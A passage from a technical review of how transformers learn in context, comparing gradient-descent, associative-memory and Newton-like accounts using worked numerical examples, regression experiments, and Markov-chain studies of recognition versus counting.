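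Even this average is one gradient step. Starting from c = 0, the step is η Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ, and with η = 1/Σᵢsᵢ it lands exactly on the minimum. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a more general version. They replace each input with features whose dot product, for any two inputs, equals a Gaussian function of the distance between those inputs. One gradient step from zero in this feature space then gives each class a score equal to the sum of its examples' similarities to the query. Dividing these scores by the total similarity gives softmax attention, and the researchers include this division in what they call a context-adaptive learning rate.

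That learning rate depends on the query and is smaller when many examples lie nearby. Because the learning rate isn't known until the query arrives, the learner can't update its model once and reuse it for every query, as it could in ordinary gradient descent. The formula is correct, but the procedure looks more like a weighted vote among stored examples than like training.

Dragutinović and colleagues also checked whether training produces this solution. They trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on a synthetic task in which each example belongs to the class of the nearest of five random points on a sphere. Each context had 100 labelled examples in five dimensions. On 512 contexts, the trained softmax network's loss, entropy and probability for the correct class almost matched those of the kernel gradient step. The researchers had tuned only two constants for that step,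 the width of the Gaussian and the learning rate. A linear-attention network similarly matched one ordinary gradient step.

The researchers call what most of their trained softmax networks do "selection", which means attending to examples that resemble the query and copying their labels. Selection is associative lookup, and the outputs of these same networks match a gradient step. Some networks instead learned "elimination", which means attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels. The Gaussian kernel fits selection but not elimination, because it gives nearby examples the most weight.

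Their comparisons also show which parts of the softmax solution matter. With the width fixed at a poor value, the adaptive learning rate helped little. With a well-chosen width and a constant learning rate, accuracy was about as good as the full softmax network's, but the loss was higher because the answers were less confident. The width, which sets what counts as similar, therefore mattered most for accuracy, and the adaptive learning rate, which comes from dividing by total similarity, mainly improved confidence. These findings hold whether or not the computation is called gradient descent.

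### Retrieval as descent on an energy

Softmax attention has a second connection with gradient descent, which comes from research on memory. A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, stores patterns as low points of an energy function. It retrieves one by starting from an incomplete or noisy version and moving downhill. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the idea to continuous vectors with the energy

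E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β kᵢ·ξ) + ½ ‖ξ‖² + constant

Here ξ is the query, the kᵢ are the stored patterns, and β is the sharpness. The gradient of this energy with respect to the query is ξ − Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ, where the pᵢ are the softmax weights. As *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) spells out, a gradient step of size 1 cancels the old query and leaves

ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢ kᵢ

This is softmax attention with the keys as values. A transformer uses the same weights to read out separate values, such as labels.

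So softmax lookup is a gradient step, but it changes the query and leaves the stored patterns unchanged. The energy contains no labels or prediction error. In the example, one step with β = 5 moves the query from (0, 1) to about (0.61, 0.79), close to the second key, and lowers the energy, excluding its constant, from −0.30 to −0.53.

Further steps show how different this descent is from learning. If the network repeats the retrieval and reads the labels with the new weights each time, it answers −0.96, −0.75 and −0.63, and then drifts towards 0. Full-batch gradient descent on the label error answers −0.80, −1.28 and −1.57 on the way to −2. The Hopfield answers drift because, at this sharpness, the two keys are too similar to form separate energy minima, and the lowest energy lies midway between them. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that patterns that aren't well separated lead to such an averaged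 state. With a sharpness of 20, retrieval would stay close to the second key and answer almost exactly −1.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update is usually enough to retrieve a well-separated pattern, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. The number of random patterns the network can store also grows exponentially with the dimension. A linear memory can hold only about as many pairs without interference as it has dimensions, so adding pairs until recall fails could distinguish the two kinds of memory. In the transformers they examined, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers averaged over smaller groups.

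Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, add a separate role for context. In their model, each stored memory has a gate, and its score before the softmax is

score = similarity to the query + λ × gate

where λ sets the strength of the gates. A context that opens the right gate widens the gap between the correct memory and its competitors, which makes retrieval exponentially more reliable. They compared a simplified version with the language model Llama-3-8B and report that the examples in a prompt narrow down the set of relevant memories, after which the query picks one. This differs from storing the prompt's examples as new pairs, since here the examples only influence which existing memory the model retrieves. It is closer to recognising a task than to learning one.

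The energy view also extends beyond attention. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each part of a transformer layer, the attention and the small feed-forward network after it, as a single gradient step on a suitable energy. This result describes the form of the layer but does not show whether the layer reduces the error on the examples in a prompt, which the gradient account of in-context learning requires.

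### What the recent theorems prove

Some theorems show that suitable weights exist. Examples include von Oswald and colleagues' construction and the propositions Dragutinović and colleagues give before they turn to trained networks. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, also present an existence result, with weights that make attention imitate a reinforcement-learning update. Like the cloned VSML learner, these constructions don't show whether ordinary training would find such weights.

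Other theorems hold for any weights at all. The most prominent comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network (MLP) whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The context has the same effect on the MLP as removing the context and adding to W the matrix

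ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa + W(a_C − a), which is Wa_C. ΔW has rank one, so it is the product of a column and a row, and it is the smallest change that gives this result for this query.

The theorem is easy to understand with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose attention outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next weight is 5. The result with the context is 15. A weight of 7.5 applied to the original output of 2 also gives 15, so the context can be described as changing the weight from 5 to 7.5. The network never computes the 7.5, and Dherin and colleagues make this clear by calling the update implicit. They also note that the result holds for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no task, and that it doesn't require attention, since a recurrent layer would also work.

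They then write the weight changes that occur as each token is added to the context as steps of gradient descent. In a remark, they acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra. If the weights change by a matrix G, the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h has the gradient −G/h, and a step with learning rate h adds exactly G. Every sequence of additive changes is therefore gradient descent on some series of losses. They find the result interesting because of the particular gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

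Under the stronger assumptions of linear attention and specially chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues show that this gradient gives one full-batch step on the squared error of the examples. The result shows that such weights exist, and it leads back to the Hebbian sum.

In their experiments with a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context and those with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the arithmetic. They then fine-tuned the MLP weights of a trained transformer by stochastic gradient descent on the same examples. The explicit and implicit updates lowered the test error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The similar direction is the more interesting finding, because any competent regression method would lower the test error, although a linear gradient step is already a good strategy for this task.

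With attention, the implicit updates shrank towards zero as the context grew, but they failed to settle when a recurrent layer of similar size replaced it. The theorem applies equally to both networks, so it can't explain why one learns better in context than the other. The explanation must lie in what training did to each.

The dependence on the query poses the same problem as the context-adaptive learning rate. Making a new weight change for every query doesn't amount to learning the task. Dherin and colleagues therefore fitted one fixed change to the changes for up to 100 queries at once, in a single-layer transformer. The more queries they included, the better the fixed change reproduced the network's answers to new queries. The theorem doesn't guarantee that one change will work for many queries, so this result is a finding about that trained network.

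Several other papers contain very general equivalences. *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* equates one linearised attention layer with one gradient step on a specific dataset, without assumptions about the layer's parameters. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) equates the output of a softmax attention layer with the prediction of a second, trained model. An equivalence that holds for any parameters also holds for layers that learn nothing useful from their context, so it can't by itself show that a network learns well because it performs gradient descent.

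The translation also works in the opposite direction. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) starts with a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds the product of an error signal and an input to the weights, so the trained layer is equivalent to attention over all its training inputs, with the error signals as values. In the worked example, converged gradient descent corresponds to linear attention with the values +2.5 and −2.5 in place of the labels +1 and −1, which gives the answer −2.5 × 0.8 = −2.

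Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, build a general framework on this correspondence. They describe a layer trained by backpropagation as an associative memory that maps each input to the error, or "surprise", that the layer's output caused. They also show that the Hebbian write of linear attention is a gradient step on the loss

−(Wk)·v

This loss falls as the match between the memory's output and the stored value increases. It has no minimum because larger weights always lower it further, so the Hebbian memory keeps responding to a pair it has already stored. The losses that Dherin and colleagues use in their general result are also linear in the weights. By contrast, the gradient of squared error vanishes once the prediction is right.

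Behrouz and colleagues themselves reject the inference that backpropagation is just linear attention applied to errors. In linear attention, the values come from the input, whatever the memory contains, but the errors in backpropagation depend on the current weights, so the memory helps generate the values it stores next. In the worked example, the delta rule writes −1.6 for the second pair only because the memory already returned 0.6.

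### Where the dispute has content

For a linear model, taking one gradient step from fixed starting weights is the same computation as storing and reading associations, so evidence that a network does one is equally evidence that it does the other. Saying that a forward pass descends some loss is uninformative, because a suitable loss always exists. The gradient account is informative only if it specifies which quantity changes and which error the change reduces. Under that account, a network learns if it moves an estimate to fit the labels, but not if it only moves a query towards a stored key.

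It is meaningful to say that a network corrects errors, because a Hebbian memory and a delta rule give different answers when keys overlap or pairs repeat. It is also meaningful to say that it takes many steps, because these move the result from the plain sum towards the full regression. Softmax lookup is a real alternative to a linear fit, as it has a different capacity and keeps its answers within a fixed range. These differences make the 2021 contrast between fast association and gradient descent meaningful, but only if "association" means more than remembering a label after one exposure.

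An intervention can test for error correction inside a network. After one full-batch step in the worked example, the model predicts −0.4 for the second key. A second gradient step would add a correction for the remaining error of −0.6 and bring the answer at the query to −1.28. If researchers change that internal prediction to the label, −1, before the second step, a learner that corrects errors should make no correction for the second pair, and its answer at the query should stay at −0.80. A network that adds the labels again would give −1.60 with or without the change.

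## Transformers trained on regression problems

The best evidence for gradient-like updates comes from small transformers trained from scratch only on regression problems. Researchers can generate unlimited problems of this kind, and they know the best possible answer to each one and exactly which tasks the network was trained on.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the setup that most of this work uses. For each prompt, they drew a new weight vector w with 20 entries and a set of random inputs, and computed each label as y = w·x without noise. The prompt alternates inputs and labels, and the network has to predict each label from its input and the pairs before it. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 32 million of these linear functions.

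Least squares can recover w exactly from 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorized training functions can't explain this accuracy, because even the closest of the 32 million would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different functions did about as well, although the closest of those would give an error of 0.5.

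Garg and colleagues also compared the transformer with two simpler methods, and it did far better than both. One method averages the labels of the nearest examples. The other estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is equivalent to both a Hebbian memory and one gradient step from zero. So this transformer does more than the single step on which the gradient and associative accounts coincide.

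When the researchers put all the examples in one region of the input space and the query in another, the transformer's error rose only to 0.004 after 40 examples. Nearest-neighbour lookup can't explain this result either. When the query instead repeated one of the examples, the error was 0.001 after just ten examples, although ten examples leave half of the 20 dimensions undetermined. A fast associator would recall a label this well after one exposure, but so would least squares, because it fits every example exactly.

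The transformer approximates least squares on inputs like those in its training data, but it is not a general least-squares solver. When Garg and colleagues tripled the scale of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares is unaffected by scale.

### A layer that takes one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down attention weights that carry out a gradient step, and then checked whether training finds them. In their construction each token holds an input and its label together, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token holds (x, 0). The key and query matrices pick out the inputs. The value matrix computes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ of a starting model W₀, and a final matrix scales the result by η/N. Adding the layer's output to token j changes only its label slot:

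yⱼ ← yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ

The layer subtracts from each label the part that the gradient step accounts for. The next layer can then run the same operation on what remains, even though no token contains the updated weights.

The two stored pairs from the previous section illustrate this. Their keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their labels are +1 and −1, and the query is (0, 1). With the division by N absorbed into a learning rate of 1, the first layer contributes −0.80 at the query and changes the labels to residuals of +0.6 and −0.6. The second layer sums these residuals, weighted by each key's similarity to the query, and contributes another −0.48. The total, −1.28, is the result of two gradient steps. Each layer computes only an associative sum, but the second corrects the first layer's error because it sums the residuals instead of the original labels.

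To test whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with one gradient step, using a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, and the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query, which for a linear predictor are its implied weights, agreed just as closely.

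They then corrected for a difference in scale and averaged the trained weight matrices with the constructed ones. The averaged network had the same loss as both. Averaging usually ruins a network unless the two sets of weights do the same thing in the same way. On inputs larger than those in training, the losses of the trained layer and gradient descent rose steeply along the same curve, because a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, damping each update, its loss fell just as it does over 50 damped gradient steps.

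This evidence extends to the network's weights and is much stronger than a match between answers. But it is strongest for a single linear layer starting from zero, where a gradient step and an association are the same computation. The match supports error correction specifically only if it also holds in deeper networks.

In the usual prompt format, inputs and labels are separate tokens, so a network first has to pair them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on this format and found that it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to all others. They take this as a sign that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. They couldn't get this to work with linear attention in the first layer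 and had to use softmax there. So even in the gradient account, in-context learning begins by associating each input with its label.

### Preconditioning and GD++

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved why a single layer ends up where it does. For Gaussian inputs and one layer of linear attention, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction of the input space. If the inputs have variance λᵢ along direction i and the prompt has n examples, the best step size along that direction is

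1 / ( (n+1)/n · λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With very many examples, the step sizes are 0.25 and 1, which fully compensates for the difference in variance. With only five examples, they are about 0.17 and 0.45, so the layer takes smaller steps and compensates less. If all variances are equal, the formula gives ordinary gradient descent. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) adds a proof that gradient-based training reaches this optimum. The one-layer result is now a standard starting point for theory, and *Context Collapse* (2026) restates the link between linear transformers and preconditioned gradient descent for networks with several layers.

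In deeper networks the match with plain gradient descent broke down almost at once. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with K layers generally did better than K gradient steps. A modified method they call GD++ matched them much more closely. Besides correcting the labels, each layer of GD++ also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

Here the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a single tuned number. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the strongest direction is too small for the weakest. The change to the inputs shrinks the strong directions most. With γ = 0.1, a direction in which XXᵀ has strength 5 drops to 1.25, and one with strength 1 drops to 0.81. The ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5, so the next gradient step can make progress in both.

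For a two-layer network that uses the same weights twice, the trained weights again matched the constructed ones closely enough that the two sets could be averaged without raising the loss. To fit GD++ to a five-layer network with separate weights, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions of GD++ and the trained network then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, and the match grew weaker on inputs far from the training range. So GD++ describes the deeper network's behaviour well, but we don't know that the network's weights implement it.

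Ahn and colleagues found some theoretical support for GD++. They proved that weights of this form are essentially critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero. They also trained three-layer networks under a matching restriction on the weights, and these converged to this form with a loss close to zero. However, they show that the loss has other critical points too.

### Which regression method, and what the probes found

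Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with several textbook methods and found that the best match changed with depth. The shallowest networks behaved most like gradient descent, deeper ones like ridge regression, and the deepest like exact least squares. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It is the Bayes predictor when the labels are noisy and the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution. When the training labels were noisy, large networks approached ridge regression with a penalty suited to the noise.

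Garg and colleagues trained their transformer only on noiseless labels. When they tested it on noisy ones, it behaved like least squares without a penalty, including the characteristic jump in error when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Both results suggest that training fixes the penalty and that the network doesn't infer it from the prompt.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate quantities in a trained network. They froze the network and fitted probes to its activations to recover the moment vector Xᵀy (the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ, where each row of X is an example) and the least-squares weight vector. Later layers contained both, and the moment vector became readable at an earlier layer than the weights. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network stores these quantities in a less simple form than the theoretical constructions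 do.

A flexible probe might compute such quantities itself from the raw examples, and Akyürek and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The probes did poorly on the input layer, where the examples are all present but unprocessed. They were also considerably worse at recovering the moment vector from a control network that had nothing to learn in context because its training tasks all shared one weight vector.

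The controls make it likely that the network computes something close to these quantities, although a later layer may not use what a probe can read. But we can't tell from the controls which method the network uses. After storing every pair, a Hebbian memory holds exactly the moment vector, and gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all need that vector too. The order in which the two quantities appear doesn't help either, since all these methods compute the moment vector before the final weights.

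### What the rate of improvement reveals

The speed at which a network's estimate improves from layer to layer is more informative. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that it improves far too fast for gradient descent. Their candidate is iterative Newton, a method that repeatedly refines an approximation M to the inverse of S = XᵀX:

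Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ,  wₖ = Mₖ Xᵀy

Each Newton iteration squares the remaining error I − MS, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by a constant factor. If M starts as η times the identity matrix, the error in w after k Newton iterations is the same as after 2ᵏ gradient steps with learning rate η. Gradient descent then also reaches Newton's estimates, only more slowly, so a researcher who found one of these estimates in a single layer couldn't tell which method had produced it. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, but each iteration still squares the error.

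For example, suppose S has strength 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent removes all the error in the first direction in one step, but only a tenth of the remaining error in the second direction at each step. The table shows how much of the error in the second direction is left.

| Steps or iterations | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
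| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.43 | less than 10⁻¹¹ |

A 12-layer network that took one gradient step per layer would leave 28% of this error. If a network leaves only 0.1%, it must be doing something faster than one gradient step per layer.

Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer as Garg and colleagues had. To measure how good the estimate was at each layer, they froze the network and refitted only its final readout for that layer. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, gave errors most similar to the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced the estimate by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

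They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the easier data. They rotated the directions at random for every prompt, so a preconditioner stored in the weights, like the one in Ahn and colleagues' theorem, would have been little use, and the network had to compute the correction from the prompt.

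This rules out the idea that each layer of these networks performs one plain gradient step. It doesn't establish that the networks use Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found a similar pattern with BFGS, another method that takes account of curvature. Their construction needs k + 8 layers for k Newton iterations, so a 12-layer network built that way would perform four iterations, not 21. The trained network therefore isn't using that construction.

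GD++ is also one of the fast methods. Plain gradient descent adds one power of S to its estimate at each step, and Newton roughly doubles the highest power at each iteration. In GD++, each layer's change to the inputs triples the highest power of S in the transformed data. Fu and colleagues mention a later variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates because it approximates the inverse implicitly. The rate therefore separates methods that correct for curvature from methods that don't, but it doesn't determine whether the faster ones should be called gradient descent.

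For the contrast between error correction and association, it matters more that Newton's method never computes a prediction error on a label. It refines M using only the inputs, and the labels enter once, through Xᵀy. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the labels stay unchanged until M is finished. A network that worked this way would be a Hebbian memory with a correction for overlapping keys. GD++ instead rewrites the labels at every layer. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two by checking whether the middle layers hold the original labels or the unexplained remainders, and by changing those values to see whether later layers respond. The refitted readouts can't distinguish them, because they show how good the estimate is and not how the network improved it.

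A transformer that matches the accuracy of a certain number of gradient steps does not necessarily carry out those steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention transformer that fits a line with slope and intercept. Its output approximates the result of two gradient steps when there are many examples. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a trained transformer had an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate. Judging by the known construction, the network seems too simple to carry out four steps. Either a more compact construction exists, or the network reaches the same accuracy in another way.

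### LSTMs learn something else

Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM in the same way on the same problems. It learned to do regression in context, but much less accurately, with errors similar to those of Newton's method after only five iterations. Its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. When they tested it on examples it had already seen, it did better on recent ones than on early ones, as online gradient descent does. Five iterations of Newton's method treat early and recent examples alike, so the LSTM isn't simply running Newton's method for fewer iterations.

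Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory explains the difference, because only the transformer can return to past examples. If so, a learner's memory limits which learning algorithms training can produce. A learner that can't revisit its examples has to update as each one arrives, and a delta rule is a natural way to do that. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's learner also consists of LSTMs, but its state is far larger, so this result gives only a weak reason to expect a delta rule in it.

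### Sequences without marked examples

In all of these experiments, the prompt consists of inputs and labels. Language models instead predict the next element of a sequence, and nothing marks one element as an input and the next as its label. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and a larger group trained transformers to predict sequences in which a hidden rule generates each state from the one before. To predict well, a network has to infer the rule from the sequence so far.

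In the first phase of the algorithm they propose, early layers combine neighbouring elements into pairs and multiply each input by an approximate inverse of the input statistics. In the second phase, a later layer needs only one gradient step. The worked example shows why one step is enough. The inverse of S turns the query (0, 1) into (−0.75, 2.125), and a plain Hebbian memory that receives this corrected query returns −2, the full regression answer, instead of −0.80. As in Newton's method, most of the computation uses only the inputs, and the labels are used at the end.

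Linear probes gave some support for this. In ordinary softmax transformers, they read out the next element more accurately with greater depth and longer context, but that would be true of almost any network that predicts well. Other probes gave more specific evidence by recovering the current input multiplied by (ZZᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where Z contains the earlier inputs, each made up of the last five observations, and λ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. Merely retrieving similar past states would not obviously require this quantity.

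On sequences with nonlinear rules, a seven-layer transformer's error fell with context length almost exactly as the error of seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers tuned the algorithm's settings for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformer, so the agreement doesn't come from curve fitting. But the agreement is only between error curves, and two good learners can have similar ones.

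### When the match holds

How closely a trained layer matches gradient descent depends on the training setup. Von Oswald and colleagues initialised the attention weights close to zero and found that the trained layer behaved like gradient descent from W₀ = 0. With some random seeds, the loss of a one-head layer stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly to the gradient-descent level, while two-head layers reached that level quickly and reliably. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not come to match gradient descent, but one trained on a few thousand tasks matched it almost perfectly.

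Zero is a good starting guess only if the tasks centre on zero, as they do in these experiments. Suppose all the tasks had slopes close to 5. A gradient learner starting from W₀ = 5 is given the example x = 1, y = 5.2, and takes one step with a learning rate of 1. Its answer at x = 3 is 15.6, of which 15 comes from the starting guess and 0.6 from the correction. In the one-layer construction, attention supplies only the 0.6, so the query token must already contain the 15. If the query token held a zero there, as it does in the experiments, the answer would leave out the starting guess.

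Transformers with softmax attention match gradient descent less closely. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax head performed worse than a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because training gave them nearly opposite weights. For small similarities s, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, so subtracting one head from the other cancels the constant and leaves approximately linear attention. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and is standard in language models, also reduced performance and agreement with gradient descent. The researchers expect these losses to matter less in large networks.

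Nearly all of this work uses independent inputs, but neighbouring elements of real sequences tend to resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect for linear attention. If the inputs correlate with one another but not with the query, a prompt of ℓ examples is worth only

ℓ_eff = ℓ (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and k₂ equals 1 for independent inputs and grows with the correlation. If every input occurs twice, for example, k₂ is 2. Without noise, 40 such examples count as 20, since the second copy adds nothing. With ρ = 1 they count as about 27, because the second copy has a new noisy label that helps to average out the noise. The formula holds only for weak correlations, and the theory can fail when correlations extend over much of the prompt.

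The error falls when the query also resembles the examples before it, and it falls much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Letey and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax's ability to give more weight to the most informative examples for each query. They did not test whether either type of attention matches gradient descent. But softmax is an advantage here and a disadvantage in von Oswald and colleagues' problems, so training on correlated sequences may favour something closer to similarity-based lookup. The good match with linear gradient steps on independent inputs may not carry over to such sequences.

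### Does a regression network have to resemble a regression solver?

A sceptic could say that these results were inevitable. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* notes that ordinary least squares already counts as an in-context learner for linear functions, and that a trained learner differs because its algorithm comes from optimisation over prompts. Noiseless linear problems with Gaussian weights have a single best predictor, the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so any network that trains well enough will approach it, whatever its internal mechanism. The objection holds almost exactly for one layer of linear attention, because Ahn and colleagues proved that the best weights for such a layer implement a preconditioned gradient step.

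The objection is right that final answers on familiar problems tell us very little about mechanism, but it is less convincing for the other evidence. The LSTM was trained with the same objective and data as the transformer but made different errors and had a different bias towards recent examples, so the task does not determine the algorithm. The training loss also doesn't specify what a network should do on inputs far larger than any in training, yet von Oswald and colleagues' single layer went wrong there in the same way as gradient descent. Finally, the best final predictor is the same whether a network improves its estimate by a tenth per layer or squares its error, so the fast convergence in Fu and colleagues' transformers tells us something about those networks.

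Some of the evidence also comes from nonlinear tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer on sine waves, and it behaved much like a small network that transforms the inputs and then adjusts its output layer with one gradient step. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions computed by random two-layer neural networks. After 100 examples its error was 0.17, the same as that of a two-layer network trained on the examples with Adam. When they gave the transformer linear functions, which it had not been trained on, it learned them more slowly than least squares would, at about the pace of the gradient-trained network.

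But other results from the same test bed support a broader form of the objection. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions in which only three of the 20 weights are nonzero, it performed almost as well as Lasso, which is designed for such cases, and better than least squares. They also trained one on decision trees, which route each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to one of 16 values. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. Nobody knows which algorithm that transformer uses, and a decision tree has no smooth set of weights for gradient descent to adjust. The regression experiments show that training can produce gradient-like learners or something faster, but they can't show that in-context learning works this way on other kinds of tasks.

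## Networks trained on Markov chains and on image labels

The same transformer architecture learns different in-context learning methods when it is trained on tasks other than regression. Some networks count how often each item follows another in the input. Others identify which training task the input came from and retrieve a stored solution. Which method a network uses depends largely on how many tasks it was trained on and for how long.

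Kirsch and colleagues showed how the number of tasks affects image classification. Each task was a version of MNIST with its own scrambled pixels and shuffled labels, as in the comparison of VSML with MAML. A transformer had to predict each image's label from the labelled images before it.

With few training tasks, the network memorised them all. It did well on those tasks from the first image and didn't improve with more examples. With more training tasks, its accuracy rose as it saw more examples in a sequence, but only on tasks it had trained on, so it was using the examples to recognise the task. With about 8,000 or more, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from Fashion MNIST. The change was abrupt. At around 6,000 tasks, runs that differed only in their random seed either memorised or generalised, and almost none fell in between.

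In some runs, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time, in one case for about 35,000 steps, before it suddenly dropped. Training on more tasks lengthened this plateau, and larger batches shortened it. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same fixed labels for part of every batch. The network memorised that easy part first and then generalised.

In a comparison of several architectures, state size predicted performance better than the number of trained weights. Architectures with equally large states learned about equally well, even though their weight counts differed greatly. An LSTM with a hidden state of 256 numbers reached only 25% accuracy on new MNIST tasks after 99 examples, while a transformer reached 74%, slightly less than VSML. A transformer's state consists of the keys and values it stores, which with the default settings total about 200,000 numbers for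 100 examples.

A learner needs this room whether it stores examples or fits a model, so the finding doesn't favour either account. A test with ten random images and random labels, which a learner can only memorise, doesn't settle the question either, because the transformer and ordinary gradient descent both reached 100%. Researchers turned to a simpler task to find out what such networks do.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

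In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) drew a fixed set of K random chains with ten states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences of 256 states. They varied K from 8 to 1,024 and tested the networks on both the training chains and new ones.

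The networks were compared with four Bayes predictors. Two of these are given the K training chains and calculate which one probably produced the sequence. The other two allow for any chain and estimate probabilities from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses which state follows which.

A small example with two states, A and B, distinguishes all four. Suppose there are two training chains, a switching chain that changes state with probability 0.6 at every step and a sticky chain that changes with probability 0.2. The sequence so far is A B A B B A.

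| Predictor | Possible chains | Evidence | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | Any | Single states | 0.50 |
| Transition counting | Any | Pairs of neighbours | 0.75 |
| Recognition by frequencies | Training chains | Single states | 0.40 |
| Recognition by transitions | Training chains | Pairs of neighbours | 0.59 |

Frequency counting gives (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), because B makes up three of the six observed states. The added 1 and 2 come from the prior and keep early estimates from being too extreme. With ten possible states instead of two, they would be 1 and 10. Transition counting uses only the states that followed A. There are two, both B, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2).

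Both training chains spend half their time in each state, so a learner that relies on state frequencies can't distinguish them and can only average their probabilities of changing state, 0.6 and 0.2, to get 0.4. Transitions do distinguish the chains, because a change of state is three times as likely under the switching chain and a repeat is half as likely. Four changes and one repeat give odds of 3⁴ × ½ = 40.5 to 1 for the switching chain, and averaging 0.6 and 0.2 with those odds as weights gives 0.59.

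Recognition needs less evidence than counting. After B B B B B A, transition counting gives a probability of 0.50 that B comes next, because nothing has followed A yet in the sequence. Recognition by transitions gives 0.26, because the repeated Bs suggest the sticky chain, and the network has already learned how that chain behaves after A. But recognition fails on unfamiliar chains. If B always follows A in a new chain, the probability from transition counting approaches 1 as the sequence grows, whereas the probability from recognition never exceeds 0.6.

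Gibson and colleagues found that nearly every network behaved like one of these predictors at nearly every stage of training. All of them began with frequency counting. Networks trained on few chains moved to recognition by frequencies and then gradually to recognition by transitions. Networks trained on many chains jumped to transition counting. Networks trained on an intermediate number of chains learned transition counting first and later replaced it with recognition, so further training made them worse on new chains.

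### The two circuits

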